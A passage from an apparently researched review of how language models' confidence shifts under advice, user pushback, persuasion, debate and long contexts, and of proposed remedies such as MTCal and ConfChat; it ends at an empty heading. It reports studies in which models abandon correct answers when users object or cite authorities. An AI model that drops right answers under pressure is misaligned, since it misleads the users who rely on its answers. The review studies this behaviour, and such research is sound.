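| Agrees | Shown | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Disagrees | Shown | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.25 |

When advice contradicted an earlier answer that was hidden from the model, confidence was at least 0.3 too low in all three models. When the answer was visible, the two errors shifted confidence in opposite directions. They almost cancelled out in Gemma 3 27B, so a test using only ordinary conversations could have missed both. In GPT-4o, the effect of disagreement was much larger.

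The researchers also divided each change in confidence by the change an ideal observer would have made. When Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its first answer, the average ratio was 2.58 after advice that disagreed with that answer and about 1.1 after advice that agreed. When it could see the answer, the ratio after disagreement was 2.0, not counting the boost in confidence from seeing the answer.

Suppose a model starts with a confidence of 0.80 and an adviser with 70% accuracy gives the other answer. The model's confidence should then be

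0.80 × 0.30 / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.63

If the adviser disagreed, an ideal observer's confidence in its answer would fall by 0.17, and it would keep that answer. A fall 2.58 times as large would leave the model's confidence at about 0.37, so it would switch to the other answer. If the adviser agreed, the ideal observer's confidence would rise to 0.90, and a rise 1.1 times as large would bring the model's confidence to 0.91.

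This example applies an average ratio to a single case, but the switching rates show that the real ratio varies with the starting confidence. The table compares the confidence below which a model should switch, by the same rule as for a document, with the confidence at which Gemma 3 12B switched half the time. The model again did not see its first answer.

| Adviser's accuracy | Switch if confidence is below | Gemma switched half the time at |
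|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Although the prompt described 50% accuracy as random chance, Gemma usually followed an adviser with that accuracy unless its own confidence was above 0.77. With 70% accurate advice and a starting confidence of 0.96, the average ratio predicts a final confidence of 0.83, which would mean keeping the answer. Gemma actually switched about half the time under these conditions, so the average badly understates how strongly a confident model reacts to advice.

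The probability scale seems to explain some of the difference between agreement and disagreement, but not all of it. A confidence of 0.80 can fall by 0.80 but rise by only 0.20, while log odds have no such limit. In the worked example, the fall to 0.37 is a change of 1.94 in log odds, and an equal rise would take the model to 0.97. That rise would be 1.6 times the ideal change, well above the observed average of 1.1.

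Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may make models too deferential, though they didn't test models without that training. They also argue that deference can't be the whole explanation, because a deferential model should overreact to agreement as well.

### Copying, context and authorship

A model might keep its first answer simply by copying it from the context. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even, which it always answered correctly, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these planted errors but only 8.8% of its own, correct answers. This rules out blind copying, but the model might still do some copying on harder questions, where it can't easily tell that the answer in front of it is wrong.

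Another possibility is that text in the context outweighs what the model learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and put their latitudes in the context, so that the evidence and the first answer both came from the context. The model still changed its first answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

A third control tested whether the source of the answer mattered. When the prompt credited the first answer to another language model of similar size, the effect disappeared. The model changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. The researchers conclude that models stick to an answer only if it is their own. But the prompt also said the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have given the model a separate reason to discount the answer.

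### Other models and the limits of the experiment

The table shows how often four models changed their answer after disagreement. The researchers put the two latitudes closer together for GPT-4o and o1-preview, which kept both models' accuracy near 78%.

| Model | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
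| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

When advice disagreed with GPT-4o's first answer, showing the model that answer hardly reduced how often it changed its mind. Without advice, it changed its answer 35.2% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 0.7% of the time when it was visible. OpenAI didn't provide logits for o1-preview, so there are no confidence results for that model. A DeepSeek chat model with 7 billion parameters changed its answer more often after agreement (47.2%) than after disagreement (33.7%), which suggests that it couldn't interpret the advice.

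The pattern also appears in questions with more than two options. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Gemma's behaviour on factual questions with four options, using Gemma's confidence in its first answer, the advice, and whether the first answer was visible. The fitted model predicted confidence and switching well on multiple-choice maths problems. The experiments didn't cover free-form answers or natural conversations.

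The adviser was also fictitious, and its accuracy was only asserted in the prompt. The prompt described the adviser as trained on exactly the same dataset, which could mean that the two models tend to make the same mistakes. The ideal observer calculation doesn't account for this. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and the adviser 70%, but the adviser is right 80% of the time when the model is right and 30% when it is wrong. Disagreement should then lower a confidence of 0.80 only to 0.73, rather than to the ideal observer's 0.63. In that case, the model's overreaction would be larger than the published ratio indicates.

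### Instruction tuning and the chat format

All of these models had further training to follow instructions and hold conversations, which can itself affect calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen3 4B and 30B, and Gemma 3 4B and 27B. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. A model's confidence in each option was the probability it assigned to that option's letter.

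The researchers ran the instruction-tuned versions with and without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. The table shows averages over the six models.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Instruction-tuned, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Instruction tuning accounts for about five-sixths of the increase in ECE, although it also made the models more accurate. The increase varied widely between models. Without the chat template, tuning raised ECE from 0.057 to 0.080 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.384 for Gemma 3 4B. The template's smaller effect may be partly due to wording, because the prompt with the template also introduced the question differently.

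### An answer in the model's turn or the user's

The same researchers then tested whether models are more confident in an answer that appears to be their own. They put an answer in either the model's turn or the user's message, and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They did this for all four options of each question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong. The table shows averages over the six instruction-tuned models.

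| Measure | Extra confidence in the model's turn | ECE, model's turn | ECE, user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 0.501 | 0.240 |

The researchers call this ownership bias. Every model showed it on every measure, but the size ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B's percentages to 46 points for Qwen3 30B's phrases. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. A tendency to please the user should have made the models more confident in the user's answers than in their own, but they were less confident.

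The prompts differed in wording as well as in whose turn contained the answer. When the answer was in the model's turn, the prompt called it "your answer" when asking for a percentage or phrase; otherwise, it said "the answer". The prompt with the answer in the model's turn also told the model to answer the question, while the other presented a question with its answer. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this wording from the effect of the turn.

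### Presenting the answer as the user's

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* proposes reducing this overconfidence by putting the question and the model's answer into a new user message and asking there how confident the model is in the answer. This needs no training and works with commercial models, but it requires one more request.

Putting the answers in the user's turn instead of the model's reduces overconfidence but leaves a lot of it. A model's confidence in the four options of a question should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the total averaged 198% to 315% when the answers were in the model's turn and 135% to 243% when they were in the user's. With the answers in the user's turn, average ECE was higher than in the base models for P(True) and percentages, but lower for phrases.

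The main test also favours any method that lowers confidence, because only one answer in four was right. In ordinary use, a model gives only its preferred answer, which was right about 73% of the time on these questions. Suppose its average confidence in those answers is 85%. Lowering it by 18 points would leave 67%, and the model would go from overconfident to underconfident.

Tests with a single answer per question are a better guide. On maths problems, questions that invite misconceptions, and MMLU questions without options, the remedy lowered average ECE by 0.06 to 0.18. It is less clear whether the remedy helps users decide which answers to trust. When the researchers compared confidence under the two prompts, they generally saw no clear distinction between right and wrong answers, and they didn't report AUROC.

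### One bias or several

Choice-supportive bias and ownership bias may be the same thing. In both, the model is more confident in an answer when it appears to have given that answer itself, and the increase disappears when the prompt credits someone else. The effects are also similar in size in Gemma 3 27B, which both groups tested. Seeing its own answer raised the model's confidence by about 0.2, and moving an answer from the user's turn to the model's raised P(True) by 0.16.

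Both groups also offer much the same explanation, that a model treats its earlier answer as a sign of the evidence that led to it. This explanation could apply even to an answer the model never chose, because nothing in the context distinguishes the model's real answer from one that a researcher has inserted in its turn.

Changing the named author of an answer can affect how a model rates the answer without affecting what the model does with it. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) had 40 model versions rate the reliability of answers from 1 to 7 and changed only the line that named the author. The same text scored 0.105 points higher when labeled as the model's own answer than when labeled as another model's, a difference of less than 2% of the scale. When the task was to correct wrong answers, all 34 versions with enough data corrected every one, regardless of the named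 author. That test was too easy to reveal a bias, but the differences in final accuracy were also small and inconsistent on a set of public reasoning questions.

Reasoning in the context can make a model less likely to abandon an answer, no matter who wrote the reasoning. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested Qwen3.5-27B on questions it got right only some of the time. After the model answered correctly, it saw a note that another participant had given a particular wrong answer. In some runs, the model first saw its earlier reasoning and answer again.

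| Note | Correct answers lost, nothing replayed | Correct answers lost, own reasoning replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 27.6% | 1.9% |
| Wrong answer with a false argument | 40.2% | 20.5% |

The same reasoning protected the model's answer almost as well when it was attributed to another participant. It also made the model less likely to correct a wrong answer. Given a note with the right answer, the model corrected its mistake 80% of the time, but only 23% of the time when it also saw its own faulty reasoning again.

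Ni's result seems to conflict with the control in which crediting an answer to another model removed the effect. This may be because Gemma was given only a letter, while Qwen was given a few sentences of reasoning, which can support an answer regardless of who wrote it. Ni also tried quoting another participant's answer without reasoning, but too many responses hit the length limit to allow a conclusion. To settle the question, researchers would need to vary the author, the turn and the reasoning separately in one model, and measure both confidence and switching.

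Overreaction to disagreement looks like a separate problem, since it was strong even when the models couldn't see their first answer. The experiments on ownership bias didn't include disagreement with the model, so they provide no evidence about this overreaction.

### The source, wording and position of advice

How much a model defers also depends on how the advice is presented. Ni tested Qwen3.5-27B on questions it otherwise almost never missed, adding a note that gave a wrong answer and was attributed to another participant, the session organiser, or a named professor. Naming the organiser or professor instead of the participant raised the error rate by about 10 points, or by about 25 if the note included a false argument. Replacing "I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure" with "The answer is B" raised it by 16 and 27 points, respectively.

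The most harmful position for a misleading note depended on its content. A bare claim did the most harm just before the model answered, with an error rate of 22%, compared with 11% when it was placed in the system message, where a developer's instructions normally go. A claim with a false argument did the most harm just before the question (67%) and the least after the answer options (40%). These error rates don't show how confident the model was in the wrong answers it adopted.

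The models in the two-turn experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones vary greatly in how easily advice changes their answers. Ni cites a 2026 test by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" changed 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

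## Conversations of several turns

Some later messages in a conversation bring new information, which should make a model more confident if it points to one answer. Others only put pressure on the model, and its confidence should then stay about the same.

### Hints that narrow down an answer

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B on conversations with helpful hints. They built two guessing games, one with 226 things (Twenty Questions) and one with 223 cities. Each turn, a model that was given the answer supplied a hint, and a second model made a guess and judged whether other answers still fit. When the answer was Bogor, for example, the hints revealed that the city is in Asia, then that it is inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia. The test used only conversations that ended with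 a correct guess and no other answers that fit. The tested models received these fixed conversations and guessed after every hint.

In a different kind of conversation, taken from the existing quiz sets GRACE and TrickMe, each question has one possible answer from the start and the clues get easier.

The same paper proposes a confidence measure called P(Sufficient). It is the probability that the model answers "yes" when shown the hints and its guess and asked whether the hints are enough to establish that the answer is exactly that guess. P(True) concerns only whether the guess is correct, so a lucky guess can deserve a high P(True) but not a high P(Sufficient).

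To compare conversations of different lengths, the researchers placed turn i of a conversation with L turns at level i / L and sorted the levels into B bins. InfoECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over those bins:

InfoECE = (1/B) Σ_b |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

InfoECE groups answers by how far the conversation has gone, rather than by confidence as ordinary ECE does, so overconfidence in some answers can cancel underconfidence in others. For example, if half the guesses at some stage are right, and a model gives the right ones a confidence of 0 and the wrong ones a confidence of 1, its average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.5, and that stage adds 0 to the InfoECE.

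Kendall's tau measures whether confidence rises from turn to turn. It is the number of pairs of turns in which confidence rose from the earlier turn to the later one, minus the number in which it fell, divided by the total number of pairs. Confidences of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 give ten pairs, with eight rises, one fall and one tie, so tau is 0.7. Ties bring tau closer to 0, which puts stated confidence at a disadvantage because models tend to state the same few numbers.

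The table gives the results for the larger models on the city game. Averaged over all turns, Llama guessed right 19% of the time and Qwen 16%.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 70B, InfoECE | Llama 3.1 70B, tau | Qwen2.5-72B, InfoECE | Qwen2.5-72B, tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Self-consistency | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
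| P(Sufficient) | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.84 |

P(Sufficient) was far better here, but so few guesses in this game were right that any measure that gives low scores has an advantage. On the quiz sets, where accuracy was higher, its lead was smaller or absent. On GRACE, for example, Llama 3.1 8B had an InfoECE of 0.11 with self-consistency and 0.24 with P(Sufficient).

P(Sufficient) also isn't an estimate of accuracy, although InfoECE scores it as one. If the hints leave four equally likely cities, a guess is right 25% of the time, so a calibrated confidence would be 0.25. But the hints don't settle the answer, so a model that judged sufficiency perfectly would have a P(Sufficient) near 0.

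A tau of 1 is too strict a standard for a single conversation. Suppose a model gives Jakarta a probability of 0.6 and Bogor and Bandung 0.2 each. A hint that the city is on the coast raises Jakarta's probability to 1, while a hint that it is inland rules out Jakarta and leaves Bogor and Bandung at 0.5 each. Confidence in the best guess should therefore rise on average, from 0.6 to 0.8, but it should fall in four conversations out of ten.

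Tracking the model's confidence in the true answer, rather than in a current guess that may keep changing, avoids this problem. With this change, the tau for Llama 70B's self-consistency on the city game rose from 0.03 to 0.63. The tau for the same model's stated confidence fell from 0.17 to −0.11, though Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe the gains from this change as general.

### The placebo test

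Confidence might rise only because the conversation is getting longer. To test this, the researchers replaced a hint with a placebo, an exchange that adds no useful information, such as "Does the city have people living in it?" and "Yes". They compared the model's average confidence before the exchange with its average confidence after the placebo and after the real hint. Some of the results for the city game are below.

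| Model and measure | Before | After a placebo | After a real hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, P(True) | 73.6% | 85.4% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, P(True) | 52.0% | 66.6% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, self-consistency | 52.4% | 53.2% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, P(Sufficient) | 14.3% | 3.0% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, P(Sufficient) | 65.0% | 53.2% | 52.0% |

In the smaller Llama, the placebo statement that the city has inhabitants raised P(True) slightly more than a real hint did. In the larger Llama, self-consistency barely changed after the placebo and rose clearly after the hint, as it should.

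Zhang, Yang and colleagues count the fall in P(Sufficient) after a placebo as a strength, because it penalises useless turns. The fall does show that the score doesn't simply rise with the number of turns. But the earlier hints remain in the conversation and support the guess as well as before, so a drop from 14.3% to 3.0% is also an error, unless the placebo made the guesses worse. The model may be treating the odd question as a sign that the game is going badly.

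Qwen2.5-72B is a counterexample to the claim that P(Sufficient) tracks evidence. A real hint lowered its average P(Sufficient) by 13 points, about as much as a placebo did. A hint can rightly lower confidence in a single conversation, as in the Jakarta example, but that doesn't explain a fall in the average. Real hints produced a statistically significant change in 27 of the 40 combinations of model, measure and game, and placebos did so in 18.

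### The same hints in one message

Laban and colleagues reported in 2025 that models do worse when they receive a task in pieces over several turns. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested for this effect by condensing the hints so far into a short summary and giving it to the model in a single message. Accuracy hardly changed. On Twenty Questions, it rose from 25% to 27% for Llama 8B and fell from 34% to 32% for Llama 70B.

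Confidence changed much more than accuracy. On Twenty Questions, average P(Sufficient) fell from 63% to 13% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 35% to 15% in Llama 70B. In the city game, Llama 8B's P(True) fell from 81% to 52%, while Llama 70B's stated confidence rose from 81% to 88%. Accuracy was about the same in both formats, so the evidence did not justify these shifts. Llama 70B's average was better in the conversation, where its P(Sufficient) of 35% was close to its accuracy of 34%. Qwen2.5-7B was right 25% of the time, so 63% was much too high and 13% was too low.

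It is hard to say which format gives better calibration overall, because the paper's reported values conflict. For P(Sufficient) in the Twenty Questions conversations, Llama 70B's InfoECE is 0.40 in the appendix but 0.13 in the main results.

### Calibration after a persuasive message

Studies of persuasion test the opposite requirement, that a model's confidence shouldn't change in response to a message that contains no evidence. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B short factual questions and then challenged the models' answers. They chose each challenge at random from a list of eight, including "Are you certain about that?", "That is a stupid response! Think before you answer" and one that suggested a different answer.

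Their measure, ECE@T, is ECE computed only from the answers at turn T. With length-normalised sequence likelihood as the confidence score, Llama's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.064 at the first turn to 0.264 after one persuasive message. It rose from 0.073 to 0.216 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and from 0.241 to 0.350 on Natural Questions. The model became overconfident. On average, in 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose, its answer changed from right to wrong.

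Each conversation lasted up to five turns but ended as soon as the model changed its answer. From the third turn on, ECE@T therefore covers only cases in which the model had already kept its answer at least once, which are probably not typical.

### The answer in the message and the pressure around it

A user who pushes back may only express doubt or may also propose another answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested these cases separately. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 TriviaQA questions, 119 of them correctly, and then received one of several follow-ups.

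| Follow-up | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Says the answer is correct | 2 | 8 |
| Says the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 |
| Disputes it and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |
| Disputes it and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 |

Most of the 15 losses in the last row are scoring errors. The model readily accepted right answers, but when faced with doubt alone, it abandoned about six right answers for each wrong one it corrected. It abandoned 77 right answers when given a wrong answer without any accusation, more than when the wrong answer came with one. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in a Qwen model and a Llama model, which abandoned 42% to 43% of their right answers under pushback and corrected 12.5% to 14% of their wrong ones.

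Tran measured four kinds of confidence in the same conversations, before and after a message that disputed the model's answer and gave a wrong answer instead. The hidden-state classifier was trained only on first-turn answers.

| Measure | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 → 0.38 | 0.56 → 0.73 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.23 → 0.41 | 0.85 → 0.63 |
| Hidden-state classifier | 0.12 → 0.26 | 0.85 → 0.65 |
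| P(True) | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.85 → 0.86 |

Sequence likelihood got much worse, as Zhang, Li and colleagues also found. This may be partly because text already in the context is easy to predict. When the user only asked Qwen to answer again, likelihood rose by 0.14 on average, although accuracy didn't improve.

P(True) was the most reliable measure. When Qwen replaced a right answer with the user's wrong one, its P(True) fell by 0.85 on average. The model therefore adopted the user's answer while assigning it a low probability of being true, which the likelihood alone did not show.

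Two experiments on the same model and question set gave conflicting results for stated confidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.44 to 0.58 after persuasion, while Tran found that it fell. The fall isn't a real improvement, because stated confidence stayed about 30 points below accuracy on average at both turns. The experiments worded both the challenges and the request for confidence differently, and either difference could explain the conflict.

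### Repeated persuasion

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, on yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and hate speech. The researchers sent the models up to four persuasive messages and asked the question again after each one. They left this check out of the conversation so that it couldn't influence what followed.

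When the models also had to rate their confidence from 0 to 5, the rating usually fell before the answer changed. In conversations where the model eventually changed its answer, the rating started at about 4.2 and fell with each message, while models that kept their answers also kept high ratings. A falling rating could therefore be an early sign that a model will change its answer.

But asking for the rating made models less resistant to persuasion in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by 19 percentage points on average, though Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B mostly became more resistant. Huang and colleagues suggest that stating a number may bring out doubts that would otherwise have had no effect, or that the extra task interferes with keeping to an answer. They didn't test either explanation.

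### MTCal

Zhang, Li and colleagues propose to repair confidence with MTCal, a small network that reads the language model's hidden states. Training takes four steps:

1. Ask the model 800 questions, challenge its answers over several turns, and mark every answer as right or wrong.
2. At each turn, sort the answers into groups by sequence likelihood and compute the accuracy of each group.
3. Give every answer its group's accuracy as a target. If 200 second-turn answers have a likelihood between 0.8 and 0.9 and 100 of them are right, the target for all 200 is 0.5.
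4. Train the network to predict the target from the average of the last layer's hidden states, and leave the language model itself unchanged.

The training minimises the squared difference between the network's output c and the target, averaged over the turns of each conversation and then over conversations:

loss = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ (accuracy of the groupᵢₜ − cᵢₜ)²

Computing the targets separately for each turn is essential, because a version that pooled all the turns helped much less at the second turn. The table shows ECE on TriviaQA at the first and second turns.

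| Model | Sequence likelihood | Network, turns pooled | MTCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.064 → 0.264 | 0.066 → 0.213 | 0.050 → 0.023 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.241 → 0.334 | 0.080 → 0.145 | 0.077 → 0.031 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.102 → 0.155 | 0.147 → 0.164 | 0.083 → 0.092 |

In one conversation, Llama named Henry IV as the first monarch of the House of Lancaster. MTCal's confidence rose from 0.65 to 0.69 and then to 0.75 as the model kept this answer through two challenges, but dropped to 0.44 when it switched to Henry of Grosmont. The rise is reasonable if answers that a model keeps after a challenge are right more often, as Pawitan and Holmes found for GPT-4-turbo.

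MTCal is probably better at setting the right level of confidence than at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. All the answers in a group share one target, so training does not reward the network for separating them. Over all turns on TriviaQA, Llama's ECE fell from 0.094 with sequence likelihood to 0.033 with MTCal. Its Brier score, which also depends on that separation, improved only from 0.222 to 0.200.

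### ConfChat

ConfChat uses MTCal's confidence while the model is writing. For each token of the answer, it works as follows:

1. Take the five most probable next tokens.
2. Add each one to the text in turn and let MTCal estimate the confidence c.
3. Combine this with the token's own probability p into a score, 0.4p + 0.6c.
4. At the first turn, pick the token with the highest score.
5. At later turns, score the candidates both with the original question alone and with the whole conversation. Add the two scores for any token that is on both lists, and pick the highest total.

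Suppose "Rome" scores 0.8 and "New York" scores 0.3 when the model is given only the question. After the user objects, the scores given the whole conversation are 0.5 for "Rome" and 0.8 for "New York". An ordinary chatbot would switch to "New York", but ConfChat adds the two scores for each answer and keeps "Rome", which totals 1.3 against 1.1.

ConfChat raised Llama's first-turn accuracy by 1.3 points on average and kept accuracy fairly stable over later turns. It did better than a prompt that warned the model about misleading users and a method that wrote the model's confidence into the conversation. ConfChat needs five extra confidence estimates for every token. Outsiders can use ConfChat and MTCal only with open-weight models.

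The first-turn score counts against any change of answer, including a correction. None of the eight challenges includes evidence, so resisting them was nearly always right in these tests. ConfChat would resist a user who points out a real mistake in the same way, and the experiments don't measure how often it would then keep a wrong answer.

### Unfamiliar kinds of persuasion

After training on TriviaQA, MTCal worked almost as well on SciQ and Natural Questions as when trained on those datasets. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that it generalises well. The questions were new, but the challenges came from the same eight sentences, so the result doesn't show how well MTCal would work when a challenge contains a long false argument, cites a forged source or comes from a polite expert.

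MTCal may be less reliable in other kinds of conversation because its targets are accuracies under one particular mix of challenges. If real users were right more often than these messages, more of the changed answers would be correct, and the learned confidence could be too low. Hidden states that indicate a right answer in one kind of conversation may not do so in another. The classifier in Tran's experiment, trained only on first turns, became much less informative after a single persuasive message.

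A better test would use some kinds of persuasion for training and others for evaluation. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) moves toward this by using five wordings for each of four kinds of pushback, because a result from one wording might not hold for others.

Defences that change the language model also work better on some models than on others. Huang and colleagues trained each of their six models on 400 of its own failures. The share of answers that withstood persuasion rose from 60% to 99% in GPT-4o-mini but only from 13% to 14% in Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the Llama model to maintain correct answers worked better, raising the share to 39%.

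### Debates between models

Each side in a debate hears the other's best arguments, which should make at least one of them less confident. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates on policy questions between pairs of models from a group of ten that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. After each of three speeches, both models privately bet between 0 and 100 on their own chance of winning.

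| Debate | First speech | Second speech | Third speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies, told that the chance is 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

Every debate has one winner, so the two sides' bets should average 50%, whoever the judges are. Overconfidence can therefore be measured even though the AI judges in the experiment often disagreed with one another and the side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time. By the last speech, the models were overconfident by an average of 33 percentage points.

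In 61.7% of debates between different models, both sides ended with a bet of at least 75% on winning. Prasad and Nguyen call this logically impossible, which is slightly overstated for a single debate, because each side bets before seeing the other's latest speech and both can have reason to think they are ahead. But this can't justify the average bet or its rise from speech to speech.

One simple remedy was to prompt the models to consider both why they would win and why their opponent could. Their confidence then rose by only 3 points during the debate, from 67.0% to 70.1%. Telling a model that its opponent was highly skilled helped less, and confidence still rose by 6.7 points.

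These bets are about winning, and a debater told to defend a position may bet high as part of the role. Debates about questions with a right answer test confidence more directly. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models debated questions about cause and effect. A model that defended its answer didn't lose confidence under criticism, and a model that gave in often became more confident in its opponent's answer than it had been in its own. The debates still corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with over 90% confidence.

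Higher confidence after a debate is poor evidence that an answer is right. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), similar agents debated whether statements were supported by their sources. The agents' confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with their confidence in the first, but at only 0.10 with correctness. Answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, slightly less often than answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7.

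### Drift over long interactions

A model's views can also shift over a long conversation or as it reads a long text. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task that filled the context with text, and asked again. In one task, two models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. In another, models read up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures and answered political survey questions.

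| Model | Changed position after debate | Changed position after reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 18.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | 27.2% |

Most of the change in the models' stated views came in the early rounds. When the models rated their agreement from 0 to 100 instead of choosing a side, GPT-5 moved 29 points from its starting view during a debate, and Claude moved 19.

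It is unclear which part of the reading caused the drift. When Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to the survey topic, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 didn't consistently shift less. The researchers suggest that a text's general slant matters more than its specific claims, but this test covered only ten topics.

Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model that is evenly split on a dilemma will often answer differently when asked twice. Most of the questions have no correct answer, so a change of position isn't necessarily an error and calibration doesn't apply. The results show that long contexts change models' views, but they don't show whether long contexts make confidence in factual answers less reliable.

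Models talking to each other also tend to agree more as the conversation goes on. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found that a score for agreement rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in turns 18 to 20, while a score for rebuttal fell from 0.16 to 0.06. Agreement late in such a conversation is therefore weaker evidence for a claim than agreement at the start.

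Neutral follow-ups seem to have a small effect on newer models. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to elaborate on their answers over five turns, with requests such as "Can you explain your reasoning step by step?" Claude's stated confidence dropped by 3.2 points on average, mostly on open-ended questions, where it fell from about 87% to 78%. The other two models' confidence changed by less than a point on average, and all three stayed near 100% on factual questions. The test used only 15 questions per model, five of them factual, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

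Harshavardhan also reports large changes in calibration, but these are doubtful. Gemini's ECE fell from 0.33 to almost 0 when the model got the same questions again in fresh conversations. Nothing carries over between fresh conversations, so the model can't have learned from the first round. The fall more likely reflects how the answers were scored.

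## The model's own reasoning and the length of the context

A model's context also grows with every token of its own reply, so a guess early in the reply affects everything after it.

Suppose the model that gave Rome a probability of 0.73 of being farther north than New York now has to reason before it answers. Its reasoning ends up favouring Rome in 73 of 100 runs and New York in the other 27.

| Context before the final answer | Rome | New York |
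|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| The question and "… so it must be Rome" | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The question and "… so it must be New York" | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Rome's average probability over the 100 runs is still 0.73, so the reasoning has added no information. Yet each run, including the 27 that are wrong, ends with a probability of 0.99 for its own answer. Self-consistency, which compares the answers across runs, would give Rome about 0.73. If the model had recalled the two latitudes while reasoning, more runs would have ended with Rome, and some of the extra confidence would have been justified.

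### Repetition with rising confidence

Early text generators could become more confident as they repeated themselves. In *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?*, See, Pappu and colleagues (2019) had the smallest GPT-2 and an older story-writing model continue prompts from an online writing forum, drawing each token from the k most probable ones. With k set to 2, GPT-2 wrote "I've always been a strong man" twice in a row and went on in much the same way. The probability of each token rose as the loop continued. Stories written by people showed no such rise, and they kept using words to which the models assigned low probabilities.

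The older model's average probability for the next word rose slightly over the first 150 words of human stories, probably because more context makes the next word easier to predict, so some increase is normal. The probability rose faster on the model's own output, and fastest when k was small.

See and colleagues attribute the loops mainly to how the software picks tokens. With k close to the size of the vocabulary, both models repeated themselves about as often as people do. At the same k, GPT-2 was almost as repetitive as the older model, even though it had learned from 45 times as much text.

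A related problem is that newer models' calibration can worsen over the course of a long answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) uses tasks whose answers consist of many small parts, each of which can be checked against a known correct answer. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the average token probability was about 0.2 near the start of an answer and above 0.5 near the end. This increase may not come from rising confidence alone, because later parts may also contain more mistakes.

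### Entropy neurons

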